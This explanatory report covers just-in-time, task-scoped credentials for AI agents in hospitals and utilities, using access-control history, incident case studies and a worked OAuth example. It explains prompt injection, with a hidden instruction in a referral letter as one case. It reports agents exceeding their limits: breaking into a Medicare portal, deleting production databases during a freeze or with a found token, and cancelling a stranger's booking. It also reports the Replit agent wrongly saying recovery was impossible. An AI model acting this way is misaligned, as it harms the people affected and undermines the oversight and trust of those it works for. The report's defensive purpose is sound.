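# Just-in-time, task-scoped permissions for AI agents in healthcare and critical infrastructure

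## Standing access, temporary access and what an AI agent changes

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps. In a hospital, an agent might read a patient's chart and draft the discharge letter. At an electricity company, one might compare sensor readings and change a transformer's setting. To do either, the agent needs a credential, which is a secret or signed object, such as a password or a key, that another computer system accepts as proof of identity or permission.

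Organisations issue most such credentials once, to cover everything the agent might need. The credentials keep working between tasks, even after people have forgotten why the agent needed them. This is called standing access. Just-in-time, task-scoped access instead grants permission when a task needs it, limits it to that task and withdraws it afterwards. If an action is consequential, a person must approve it first. This approach and several of its difficulties predate AI agents by decades.

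### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that person or program may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a wall around each protected object, with a door and a guard. The guard must be able to recognise each visitor and must also know which visitors may enter. A records system can verify that a request comes from the billing department's software, but that alone is not a good reason to release a psychiatrist's notes.

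Credentials come in a few common forms. A password is a secret that a person types. Like a password, an API key is a secret, but it is a long random string that a program attaches to its requests to another program. API stands for application programming interface, the set of requests that a piece of software accepts from others. A service account belongs to a program instead of a person; the job that backs up a database every night probably logs in through one. A server issues a token after checking some other credential, and the token often carries an expiry time and a list of permitted operations. Saltzer and Schroeder had already defined something similar, a "capability", as an unforgeable ticket.

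Many keys and tokens work for whoever holds them, so a thief needs nothing else to use them. This matters most for static credentials, which stay valid for a long time and grant the same permissions whatever the holder is doing.

### Least privilege, and why organisations settled for roles

Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight design principles. The best known, least privilege, is that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that people and programs make mistakes, and limiting permissions limits the damage a mistake can do. A second benefit is that investigators have fewer programs to examine after a misuse, because fewer programs could have caused it.

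The 1975 principle of least privilege can be read broadly or narrowly, depending on what "job" means. A nurse's job can be a post held for ten years or the ten minutes it takes to give one patient one drug. The narrow reading already calls for task-scoped permissions, but organisations mostly adopted the broad one.

They did so through role-based access control. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, argued that many companies and civilian agencies were wrong to rely on discretionary access control, which lets users decide who else may open the files they control. In a role-based system, an administrator attaches permissions to roles and assigns people to those roles. A pharmacist's role might include dispensing drugs but not prescribing them. The administrator makes one assignment when a pharmacist arrives and removes it when the pharmacist leaves. According to the *Role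 Based Access Control* pages of NIST, the US standards institute, the model is appealing because roles in an organisation stay fairly stable, while users and permissions are numerous and change quickly. The model became an American industry standard in 2004.

NIST also addresses an objection that would be obvious in a hospital. Dr X should see patient Y's chart only while treating patient Y, but the role "doctor" does not identify the patient. The 1992 model lets a user carry out an operation *only if* the role permits it, not *whenever* the role permits it, so designers may add further conditions at the moment of access. The model does not specify how they should do that. On this reading, a role defines the largest set of permissions its holder could ever receive, and something else has to determine which of them the current work requires.

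Thomas and Sandhu (1997), in *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)*, tried to supply that something else. They began from the way that conventional systems store permissions. If S is the set of subjects (users and programs), O the set of objects and A the set of actions, then the permissions P in force are a set of triples:

P ⊆ S × O × A

One triple might be (nurse 7, chart 12, read). When a request arrives, the system looks for the matching triple and allows the request if it finds one. Nothing in the triple records what the access is for or how often it has already happened. Thomas and Sandhu added two further sets:

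P ⊆ S × O × A × U × AS

U holds limits on use and validity. AS holds "authorization-steps", each the electronic counterpart of one signature on one form. In one example, any sales clerk may sign sales orders, but a specific clerk, Tom, signs order 1208. His signature switches on the permissions that this order needs. Each use of a permission lowers a counter, and the permission switches off when the counter reaches its limit. A supervisor's system could also put the step on hold, which suspends its permissions without cancelling them.

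They called the result "just-in-time need-to-do permissions". Without automation, they argued, permissions come on too early or too late and probably stay on long after the work has ended. To prevent this by hand, an administrator would have to follow the progress of every running task, which they considered impossible. Roles exist mostly because nobody could reassign each person's permissions for each piece of work. But their scheme required someone to write down the workflow in advance, so that the system could match each signature to the permissions it enabled. This suits sales orders well, since they all go through much the same steps.

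### Temporary access for human administrators

Just-in-time access did catch on for one group, the administrators whose accounts can change or delete nearly anything. The simplest example is sudo, a command on Linux and related systems. An administrator works from an ordinary account and types "sudo" before any command that needs full powers. The system asks for a password, then runs the command with those powers. According to Miller's manual page *sudoers_timestamp(5)* (2023), sudo by default does not ask for the password again for five minutes, and each sudo command restarts the five minutes. An administrator who runs one every four minutes can therefore work all afternoon after entering the password once.

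Companies use more elaborate versions. In Privileged Identity Management, a service for Microsoft's cloud, an employee can be "eligible" for a powerful role without holding it. To use the role, the employee activates it for a limited period and gives a reason. The organisation can also require a second proof of identity and a designated approver's consent. According to Microsoft's documentation, an eligible employee who has activated a role has the same access as someone who holds it permanently. Until the period ends, someone who activates a role to reset one account can reset every account the role covers. The service limits how long the employee has access but does not restrict that access to the task.

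Even in this form, Australian guidance treats just-in-time administration as an advanced measure. The Australian Signals Directorate grades organisations on eight baseline defences, the Essential Eight, at maturity levels from Zero to Three. Its *Restrict administrative privileges* includes just-in-time administration for most privileged accounts only at Level Three, while the government bodies concerned need only reach Level Two. At Level Two, privileged access to a system can last twelve months before anyone must confirm that the holder still needs it, unless the account goes unused for 45 days. An AI agent that logs in every night would never reach the 45-day limit, so it could keep its access for the full twelve months without that check.

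### What an agent changes

A conventional program follows steps that its programmers wrote down, so a reviewer can read the code and list the permissions it needs. An agent's model picks each step after seeing the result of the last. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate and partners, 2026), joint advice published in May 2026 by six agencies from five countries, puts privilege first among its five classes of risk. It distinguishes agents from software that only generates text because agents plan and act without needing a human to intervene. Thomas and Sandhu relied on a fixed workflow to attach permissions to, and an agent doesn't have one. The easy solution is to give the agent every permission it might conceivably need.

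Time limits on access give less protection when an agent works much faster than a person. A person can do little harm in sudo's five minutes, but a program that sends ten requests a second can send 3,000, and an organisation can run many copies at once. Some agents also start sub-agents to carry out parts of a task, as TechInformed noted in its report on the joint guidance. Each sub-agent needs credentials, and the quickest solution is to pass on the parent's. An investigator may then find a single account name in the logs for the work of a dozen agents.

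Agents also read text written by strangers. An attacker can put instructions in that text in the hope that the agent will follow them, which is called prompt injection. The joint guidance gives the example of a phishing email whose text persuades an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why prompt injection is hard to fix. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a web form that expects, say, a surname. Programmers can stop it by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model receives both as one run of text and has no built-in distinction between them. Developers can train a model to prefer its owner's instructions, or mark the parts that are only data, but in the NCSC's view these methods add a distinction that the technology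 itself lacks. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency as saying the attacks "may never be totally mitigated".

The NCSC prefers to think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase goes back to Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

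A confused deputy is a trusted program that somebody induces to use its permissions on behalf of a person who lacks them. Hardy could not find a faulty line in the compiler. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company gave the compiler an extra permission. The compiler then held authority from both the company and the user, and could not indicate which it was using. Hardy proposed that the user hand over permission to write to a file together with the choice of file. A user who had no right to the billing file would then have had no permission to hand over.

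A hospital agent with a service account for all records is in the same position as the compiler. It acts with the hospital's authority but may take instructions from an outside referral letter. Suppose the letter contains a hidden line telling the agent to collect other patients' test results. If the agent's credential opens only the chart of the patient in the letter, the records system refuses the request even if the model follows the hidden instruction. This is the reason to put the limit in a policy decision point, a component outside the agent that decides whether to allow each request.

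### Four controls in one phrase

The term "just-in-time, task-scoped" covers four controls: a permission's lifetime, its scope, the timing of the decision to allow an action, and approval. A product can have one without the others, as Microsoft's service does. Suppose a doctor asks an agent at ten in the morning to draft one patient's discharge letter.

A permission's lifetime is how long it lasts. If a permission expires at 10:30 in the morning, a thief who finds the credential in a log file that evening cannot use it, and neither can an agent that someone forgot to switch off. A short lifetime gives much less protection against an agent that goes wrong at 10:05, while the permission is still valid.

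The hospital needs to give the agent's permission a narrow scope, meaning a limit on the operations and data it covers. This reduces the possible damage if the agent is hijacked or misunderstands its task, but it cannot prevent the agent from misusing access that the task requires. For example, an agent with permission to write the discharge letter can write the wrong dose in it. Somebody also has to work out the right scope from a request in everyday language, and if they make it too narrow, the agent cannot write the letter.

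The timing of an access decision also matters, because a credential reflects the facts when it was issued. Twenty minutes later, the patient may have moved to another doctor's care, or a repair crew may have started work on a power line that was safe to switch on when a controller approved it. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to check every access to every object, and they distrusted designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Checking permission just before each action guards against actions that were right when approved but have since become wrong. However, work stops whenever the system can't reach the policy decision point.

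Approval adds judgment from outside the agent, which can stop an action that is within the allowed time, scope and current rules but is still a bad idea. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for a rule that allows for human judgment before access. They also favoured locks that need two keys held by different people, because then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open them. That argument supports third-party approval, in which the approver is neither the agent nor the person who set the task but, for example, the owner of the data or a second employee. These benefits assume that approvers look at what they approve, which gets harder as the agent gets faster.

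The arrangements described so far combine the four controls quite differently.

| Arrangement | Lifetime | Scope | When the decision falls | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static API key | Until someone revokes it | Everything its account may do | When someone issues the key | None for each action |
| Role | As long as the person holds the role | Everything in the role | Permissions set in advance; role checked at each request | None for each action |
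| sudo, default timeout | Five minutes from the last command | Usually any administrator's command | Password check at the start of the window | None |
| Privileged Identity Management | A period within a set maximum | The whole role | When the user activates the role | Optional second person |
| Thomas and Sandhu's authorization-step | Until use runs out or the step becomes invalid | The permissions of one step | When a task calls for the step | One person from a listed group |

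### Why healthcare and infrastructure raise the stakes

When it announced the joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks. On the same day, its American partner, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026), wrote that organisations were increasingly building agents into mission-critical environments. The controls therefore have to work in environments where, according to the agencies' advice, organisations should hardly be using agents yet.

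In an office, a backup can repair many mistakes, but it may not repair all of them. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list and could not put them back. Hospitals and utilities have far worse cases. A patient cannot change a leaked HIV status as they would a leaked password. When a breaker opens or a pump stops, the physical effects may occur before anyone has read the log.

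Refusing access whenever there is doubt can harm patients. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended refusal as the default, reasoning that a faulty mechanism that refuses too much is safe because people notice quickly. That was sensible for a time-sharing computer in 1975, but in an emergency department, a doctor who cannot see a patient's allergies will notice at once and the patient may still come to harm. The same paper lists denial of use as one of three kinds of security violation, alongside improper disclosure and improper modification. Its example is an intruder who keeps legitimate users out, but an over-strict policy has the same effect on the patient. Hospitals therefore keep emergency access, a procedure that lets clinicians open a record outside their normal permissions, with a stated reason and a later review.

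Withdrawing access poses a similar problem. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that if an owner revokes a permission while someone is using it, letting the user finish may be unacceptable and cutting them off may be badly disruptive. Losing access to a document is an annoyance, but in operational technology (the computers and controllers that run physical equipment), an agent that loses its permission halfway through a switching sequence could leave the equipment in a state that nobody planned for. The Australian Signals Directorate designed the eight defences in its *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017) for internet-connected office IT, and it acknowledges that operational technology may need different ones.

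## Incidents in which standing access caused harm

One way to judge the four controls is to ask whether a shorter lifetime, a narrower scope, a fresh decision just before the action or an approval would have stopped real incidents. The answers are guesses, and they depend on facts that organisations often keep private, such as the age of a stolen password.

The two most damaging incidents, at Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare, did not involve AI, but they show how dangerous standing access already was in energy and healthcare. The Drift token theft, the Replit deletion and the gym booking involved AI products but no hospitals or industrial plants. In at least two healthcare incidents, AI software gained access it should not have had.

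### Two incidents in healthcare

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare statistics portal.

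OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions "without a private account or password". The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records or personal information. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in *Press conference* (2026) that there was no sign of a broader compromise of the agency's network, though investigations were continuing.

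A shorter credential lifetime would not have helped, because there was no credential to expire. But OpenAI had given the agent one broad permission, to contact outside websites. OpenAI could have narrowed it with a gateway that let the agent reach only approved sites. However, a list of approved sites for research on medical spending would probably have included a Medicare statistics portal, and the agent got in through that portal's public interface, so the gateway would also have needed to distinguish malicious queries from ordinary ones. A person might have stopped the agent if it had needed approval to try something new after failing at the first agency.

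Nobody withdrew the agent's access in time because nobody had noticed the problem. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review covering billions of runs. On 10 September, twelve weeks after the break-in, it emailed Services Australia at an address for tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Services Australia began repairing and hardening its systems, and the government ordered an urgent review and sought advice on whether to refer the matter to the federal police. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes the security researcher Ax Sharma, who argues that if OpenAI could not detect the incident in real time, other organisations should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring.

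A smaller incident in Ontario is a clearer example of standing access. On 23 September 2024, an AI note-taker joined an online meeting where hospital staff discussed patients with liver disease. According to *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026), it got in through the personal calendar of a doctor who had left the hospital fifteen months earlier but was still on the recurring invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the transcript and a summary to 65 people, twelve of whom no longer worked there. The software barely counts as an agent, because it could only listen and send email.

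The note-taker could not have joined if the invitation had expired when the doctor left or had needed renewal every few months. Checking each participant against the current staff list would also have kept it out. Requiring the host to admit people one by one might have worked too, if the host was paying attention.

Brinsa also cites a survey by Imprivata, a company that sells login systems to hospitals. Of 250 American healthcare leaders, 72% said people in their organisations at least occasionally deployed AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. An IT department can't set an expiry date on a tool it doesn't know about, but it can close the accounts and cancel the invitations the tool uses.

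### Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare

In the spring of 2021, criminals entered Colonial Pipeline's IT system using the password to an old virtual private network (VPN) account, which lets someone outside a company connect to its internal network. Colonial's pipeline carries fuel from Gulf Coast refineries to the American East Coast and supplied roughly 45% of the fuel used there, according to Fortune (2021). The criminals launched ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's files so that they can demand payment to unlock them. Colonial shut the pipeline, and fuel ran short across the Southeast.

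Dark Reading reported that Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told senators the VPN profile "was not intended to be in use". In the exchange published in the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Portman Presses President and CEO of Colonial Pipeline*, he confirmed that it needed only a password. He insisted that the password was complicated. At a House hearing the next day, he said an employee had apparently used the same username and password on at least one other website, from which the criminals got them, according to the Texas Food and Fuel Association's *Colonial CEO Says Poor Password Practices Led to Ransomware Attack*. It is unclear how long the password had been valid, but it still worked after the company thought the VPN was out of use.

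Of all the incidents, this one is probably the best argument for making access expire. A rule like the Australian one, which ends privileged access after 45 days without use, would have closed the account if it had been idle that long. Checking at login whether anyone still needed the account, or asking a manager to approve the connection, would probably have worked too. It is less clear whether a narrower scope would have helped, because the public testimony contains little about how the criminals got from the VPN to the systems they encrypted.

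Change Healthcare handles payments and insurance claims for American pharmacies, doctors and hospitals. It processes 15 billion transactions a year, according to SC Media's *Change Healthcare incident caused by compromised Citrix credentials*. On 12 February 2024, criminals used stolen login details to enter a portal that gave remote access to desktops. Andrew Witty, chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, told a House subcommittee that the criminals then moved to other systems, copied data and launched ransomware nine days after they first got in (*Testimony of Andrew Witty*, 2024).

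Pharmacists had to submit claims by hand, and some medical practices struggled to pay their staff. By 26 April, UnitedHealth had advanced healthcare providers more than $6.5 billion in loans and early payments. Witty decided to pay the ransom, reportedly $22 million. He told Congress that the stolen files could cover "a substantial proportion of people in America". Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk* puts the proportion at a third. After the attack, UnitedHealth replaced thousands of laptops, changed its credentials and rebuilt Change's data centre network.

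Most of the test's answers for Change Healthcare are unknown. Witty did not say how long the login had been valid or what its owner was supposed to do with it. A login that expired the same evening might still have been enough, because the criminals moved on to other systems and may have found other credentials there. A narrower scope might have confined them to one part of the network, but only if the surrounding systems had no weaknesses of their own. Making a new decision about whether to grant access helps less when a thief looks like an employee with a valid login.

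UnitedHealth did not know how the criminals had got in, so it cut all connections to Change's data centres. Witty defended the decision but called it "extremely disruptive". An organisation that knows what each credential can reach and which task each permission serves has a better chance of withdrawing only the suspect permissions.

Neither company had multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code sent to a phone, at the point where the attackers got in. Colonial now requires it. UnitedHealth already did, as Roll Call (2024) reported, but had not applied the rule to this portal. A policy that all permissions must expire could fail in the same way if one system were forgotten. Multi-factor authentication would probably have stopped both attacks without any change to what the accounts could do. It is harder to apply to an agent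 that works unattended at night, since nobody is there to read the code. The security of an agent's credentials therefore depends more on short lifetimes and narrow scopes.

### The Drift token theft

Drift is an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft, a sales software company. Many companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. Drift accessed those records with tokens issued through OAuth, a standard method for giving one program access to another without handing over a password. The user consents once, and the program receives an access token and often a refresh token, which it can later exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again.

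Google security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that, from at least 8 to 18 August 2025, someone used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The thieves then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys, which could have let them into more systems.

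Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace pending an investigation. Google advised customers to replace every credential connected to Drift and to limit how long a Salesforce session could last.

Google's account omits the age of the tokens and how the thieves got them, so it is unclear how much a shorter lifetime would have helped. If the thieves copied the tokens once, short-lived ones would have stopped working well before 18 August. If they could return to the place where Drift stored its tokens, they could have collected new ones. Someone with a stolen refresh token can likewise renew the access token each time it expires. Even if a token lasted only an hour, a program could use it to copy a great deal of data.

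The same theft provides some evidence for narrow scope. The thieves also had tokens for Drift's email connection, which they used on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. According to Larsen and colleagues, they could reach only the accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not others at the same company. The Salesforce tokens gave access to far more, including lists of users, customer accounts and support cases. A chat product may need to look up the person it is chatting with, but it seems to have little need to export support cases in bulk. A policy decision point that tied each request to a current chat would probably have refused the exports. Salesforce's customers could also have required a person to approve any bulk export.

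The Drift incident mattered because the agent's maker held credentials for hundreds of other companies' records, although the agent itself did nothing wrong. A hospital that connects an outside vendor's agent to its patient records takes on a similar risk. The AI Incident Database lists a related case at Catholic Health, an American hospital group. Its vendor Serviceaide, which sells AI agents, misconfigured a database and left medical records, insurance details and login credentials exposed from 19 September to 5 November 2024. Nobody has confirmed any misuse. Limits on the agent's tokens would not have prevented the exposure, because the data was accessible without a token.

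### Two coding agents and two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit that writes and runs software based on users' descriptions. The agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It did this during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems, and despite instructions not to proceed without human approval.

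The agent was working in development, where programmers try things out, but it could also write to the production database, the one in real use. It therefore already had the permission it needed for the deletion. It is unclear how long it had held that access. A shorter time limit would not have helped, because the deletion happened during the agent's work, and any limit short enough to prevent the deletion would probably have prevented the work too.

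The incident is more relevant to human approval. Lemkin's side had, in a sense, already required approval, but apparently only by telling the agent so. If the database or some other component outside the agent had enforced the freeze or the approval rule, it would have blocked the deletion whatever the model decided.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was automatically separating development and production databases "to prevent this categorically", Tom's Hardware reported. This narrows the agent's scope and should stop the same accident from recurring, but it leaves open how to handle tasks that require the agent to change the production database. Replit also improved its tools for restoring data and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

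Lemkin got the data back, although the agent had told him that restoring it would not work. The agent also apologized and blamed panic, but its explanation is weak evidence about the cause, since it had been wrong about the recovery. According to The Stack, a rollback on Replit affects the entire development environment, including the user's own edits and any database changes. That may be acceptable for one person's project, but a hospital that restored yesterday's copy of its records could lose everything clinicians had entered since.

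In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's production database and its backups within seconds. Sumsub's *AI Agent Confesses to Deleting Entire Startup Database, Causing 30-Hour Outage* (2026) reports that the agent used a token it had found for Railway, the company that hosted the database. In a message quoted by Euronews (2026), the agent said it had been trying to fix a credential mismatch and acknowledged that nobody had asked for the deletion. Rental firms temporarily lost access to their bookings. PocketOS later recovered the data.

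ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* presents the case as a warning about identity security, and the test supports that reading. The agent came across the token while working on something else. If the token had expired when the job that needed it ended, the agent could not have used it. The token's age is unclear, so expiry would probably, but not certainly, have prevented the deletion. A token that could not delete databases, or at least could not affect the backups, would have been a more reliable protection. Railway could also have asked a person to confirm the deletion.

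### The gym's waiting list

ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster, made the Australian gym case public on 10 August 2026. A man called Andrew had asked an agent to book him into a popular class. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for agents, with Anthropic's model Claude. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent found that it could book classes further ahead than the gym allowed and that the gym's system let one customer cancel another's booking. It removed the person at the top of a waiting list, which moved Andrew from fourth place to third.

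Andrew told the agent to undo this, but it couldn't. The system checked identity when someone made a booking or joined a waiting list, so the agent couldn't add a different customer. The system did not check identity for cancellations.

News outlets disagree about whether Andrew's request came before the first cancellation, which affects how much blame he deserves. Android Authority reports that he asked whether the agent could move him up the list, and that the agent then tested the system. The Next Web reports that the first cancellation came before he asked. Florian Roth, a security researcher, argued that Andrew had asked for something no legitimate feature could provide. In both accounts, Andrew had not approved the removal of another customer.

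Expiry would have made no difference, since the agent was using Andrew's access for Andrew's task. The gym's server would have prevented the removal if it had checked whose booking the agent wanted to cancel when it received the request. The gym presumably never meant to let customers cancel each other's bookings, but the permission it gave them allowed it. Andrew could have partly protected himself with a gateway that let the agent make bookings but not cancel them.

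The Australian Signals Directorate responded by advising people to review and approve their agents' actions, particularly where other users may be affected. It classes the agent's behaviour as specification gaming, which means achieving an objective in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted. Approval would have worked here if Andrew had understood the request, but a message showing only a booking number would not have told him that the booking belonged to someone else. The person on the waiting list would have been a better judge, but nobody seems to have contacted them, even afterwards.

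The agent did ask for approval once, when Andrew told it to report the flaw to the company behind the booking software and it sent him a draft of the email first. The company told ABC News that it does not discuss specific security matters, so it is unclear whether the flaw has been fixed. The journalist Graham Barlow now ends every prompt to an agent with an instruction not to do anything irreversible without asking. That may help, but the Replit agent caused harm despite a similar instruction.

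News reports are a skewed sample for judging the controls. When an unused password expires before anyone steals it, there is no incident to report, so expiry probably prevents more harm than these cases suggest. The answers in the table assume that something outside the agent enforces each control and that approvers understand what they are approving.

| Incident | Shorter lifetime | Narrower scope | Fresh decision | Approval |
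|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, 2026 | No; the agent used no credential | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly |
| Ontario note-taker, 2024 | Yes | Yes, with an invitation to one meeting only | Yes | Probably |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Yes, if access ended when use did | Unknown | Probably | Probably |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly, at login |
| Drift, 2025 | Unknown | Would have reduced the loss | Probably | Probably, for bulk exports |
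| Replit, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes, by enforcing the freeze | Yes |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Probably | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Gym booking, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

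## How a temporary credential for one task is issued, used and revoked

American health insurers often require prior authorization for an MRI scan, which means the insurer must agree to pay before the patient has the scan. The doctor's office sends a form and the notes that justify the scan. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent for this paperwork, and at 14:00 Dr Osei asks it to prepare a request for patient 48213. The agent has to read that patient's clinical notes and send the finished request to the insurer. It doesn't need to read other patients' notes, or to still have access to this patient's notes tomorrow.

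The hospital and its staff are invented, but published standards or drafts cover nearly every step. Most of these standards and drafts extend OAuth, the method Drift used to access Salesforce. In OAuth, an authorization server issues tokens and a resource server accepts them. In this example, the hospital runs the authorization server, which is also the policy decision point, and its patient records system is the resource server.

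### The first credential

An agent must prove its identity before it can request anything. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating an agent as a "workload", the industry's word for running software. A platform gives a program a short-lived credential, called a workload identity, after checking facts such as which machine it runs on and whether its code has been altered. The platform ties the credential to a pair of cryptographic keys. The program signs messages with the private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

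Kasselman and colleagues also want to keep every credential away from the language model. Ordinary software around the model attaches the credential to each request, so a hidden instruction cannot make the model reveal it. The instruction could still make the model request something harmful.

An agent seems to need a credential in order to ask for one. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) call this the "bootstrap paradox" in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a survey of 89 sources. They resolve it by separating identity from permission. The platform can confirm the agent's identity because it started the agent, and the first credential proves only that identity. It doesn't give the agent access to the records system. To access a patient's notes, the agent must present the credential to the authorization server together with evidence that Dr Osei is signed in.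 A thief who copies the first credential still lacks that evidence, but a thief who takes over the running agent can wait for the next doctor to assign a task.

In practice, many organisations skip the first credential. According to *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an exploratory draft by an Anthropic engineer, this happens because staff create agents for each channel or project but usually have no authority to set up credentials in the systems those agents will use. The agents therefore end up sharing one credential, and the systems cannot distinguish one agent's actions from another's. The draft proposes that an administrator decide once to trust the platform's signature. Those systems would then accept each new agent the first time it appears, with permissions based on properties the platform has signed, such as the agent's team.

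This mostly shifts the master key's power to the platform's signing key, and whoever controls that key can invent agents at will. The change is probably still an improvement, because a hospital can guard one signing key more closely than hundreds of copies of a password. Much of Carleton's draft, including most of its security analysis, consists of placeholders.

### Requesting one patient's notes

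The agent now gets permission through token exchange, which *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines. It sends the authorization server a "subject token" for Dr Osei and an "actor token" for itself, and receives a new token. The standard allows either impersonation or delegation. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only Dr Osei, so the records system cannot detect that software made the request. Under delegation, the token names both Dr Osei and the agent. A hospital that wants usable logs has to require delegation, because a request without an actor token can only produce impersonation.

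The agent must also describe the access it wants. An ordinary OAuth request uses a "scope", a short label such as "read notes". *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, replaces the label with a structured description. One example, based on Norway's e-health system, is close to the MRI case. A physical therapist requests one patient's record, giving the patient's identifier, the reason, and the therapist's own profession and department.

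A single description in this format covers every combination of the values it lists, which can be more access than the task needs. If the agent lists the actions "read" and "submit" and the documents "clinical notes" and "insurance request", it is requesting all four combinations, including permission to submit the clinical notes. In token exchange, each scope likewise applies at every system listed in the token request. The hospital therefore issues one token for reading the notes and, later, a separate one for submitting the insurance request.

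The authorization server compares the request with the role ceiling, the largest set of permissions that an agent in this role may ever receive. Suppose prior-authorization agents may read notes, imaging reports and insurance details for up to fifteen minutes, and may submit requests. The server should also check that Dr Osei treats patient 48213, or else the agent could become a confused deputy and fetch records that the doctor may not see. If R is what the agent requests, C is the role ceiling and D is what the doctor may do, then the server should grant nothing outside

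R ∩ C ∩ D

The request passes, and the server signs a token. The signature prevents the agent from changing any of the fields.

| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (iss) | The hospital's authorization server | Identifies who signed the token |
| Subject (sub) | Dr Osei | The person for whom the agent is acting |
| Actor (act) | Prior-authorization agent 7 | The program doing the work |
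| Audience (aud) | The patient records system | The only system that should accept the token |
| Issued at (iat) | 14:00 | Start of the ten minutes |
| Expiry (exp) | 14:10 | End of the ten minutes |
| Token ID (jti) | A unique string | Lets staff trace or revoke this one token |
| Confirmation (cnf) | A fingerprint of the agent's public key | Ties the token to that key |
| Actions | Read | No writing or deleting |
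| Data types | Clinical notes | One type of document |
| Identifier | Patient 48213 | One patient |
| Reason for request | Prior authorization for an MRI scan | Evidence for auditors |

None of these checks can confirm that Dr Osei meant patient 48213. If the agent misread her message and asked for another of her patients, the request would still be within the ceiling and the server would grant it.

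### Making a stolen copy useless

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, specifies tokens that also require proof that the sender holds a private key. According to Spring's Java documentation, *OAuth 2.0 DPoP-bound Access Tokens*, the authorization server ties the token to the agent's public key when issuing it. With each request, the agent sends a short proof signed with the private key, and the records system checks that the proof matches the key in the token, so someone who finds the token in a log file can't use it without the private key.

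How much key binding would have helped in the Drift case depends on where Drift would have kept the keys, because a thief who can read tokens from a server's disk can read private keys stored there. Key binding also does not protect against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent signs its harmful requests with the correct key.

### Approval on the doctor's phone

By 14:04 the agent has read the notes, and by 14:06 it has drafted the request. Submitting it will send medical information outside the hospital, so the hospital requires a clinician's approval. The agent asks the authorization server for permission to submit, and the server sends a notification to Dr Osei's phone. Once she approves the submission there, the server issues the second token, which works at the insurer's system for this one submission.

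Approval on a separate device uses a protocol called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). The device is separate because a hijacked agent might control what appears in its own window or report a click that never happened. Kasselman and colleagues therefore don't count a confirmation inside the agent's interface as authorization until the authorization server has turned it into a grant. They also acknowledge that CIBA fits agents imperfectly, because it assumes the need for approval is known at the outset, whereas an agent may discover it halfway through a task.

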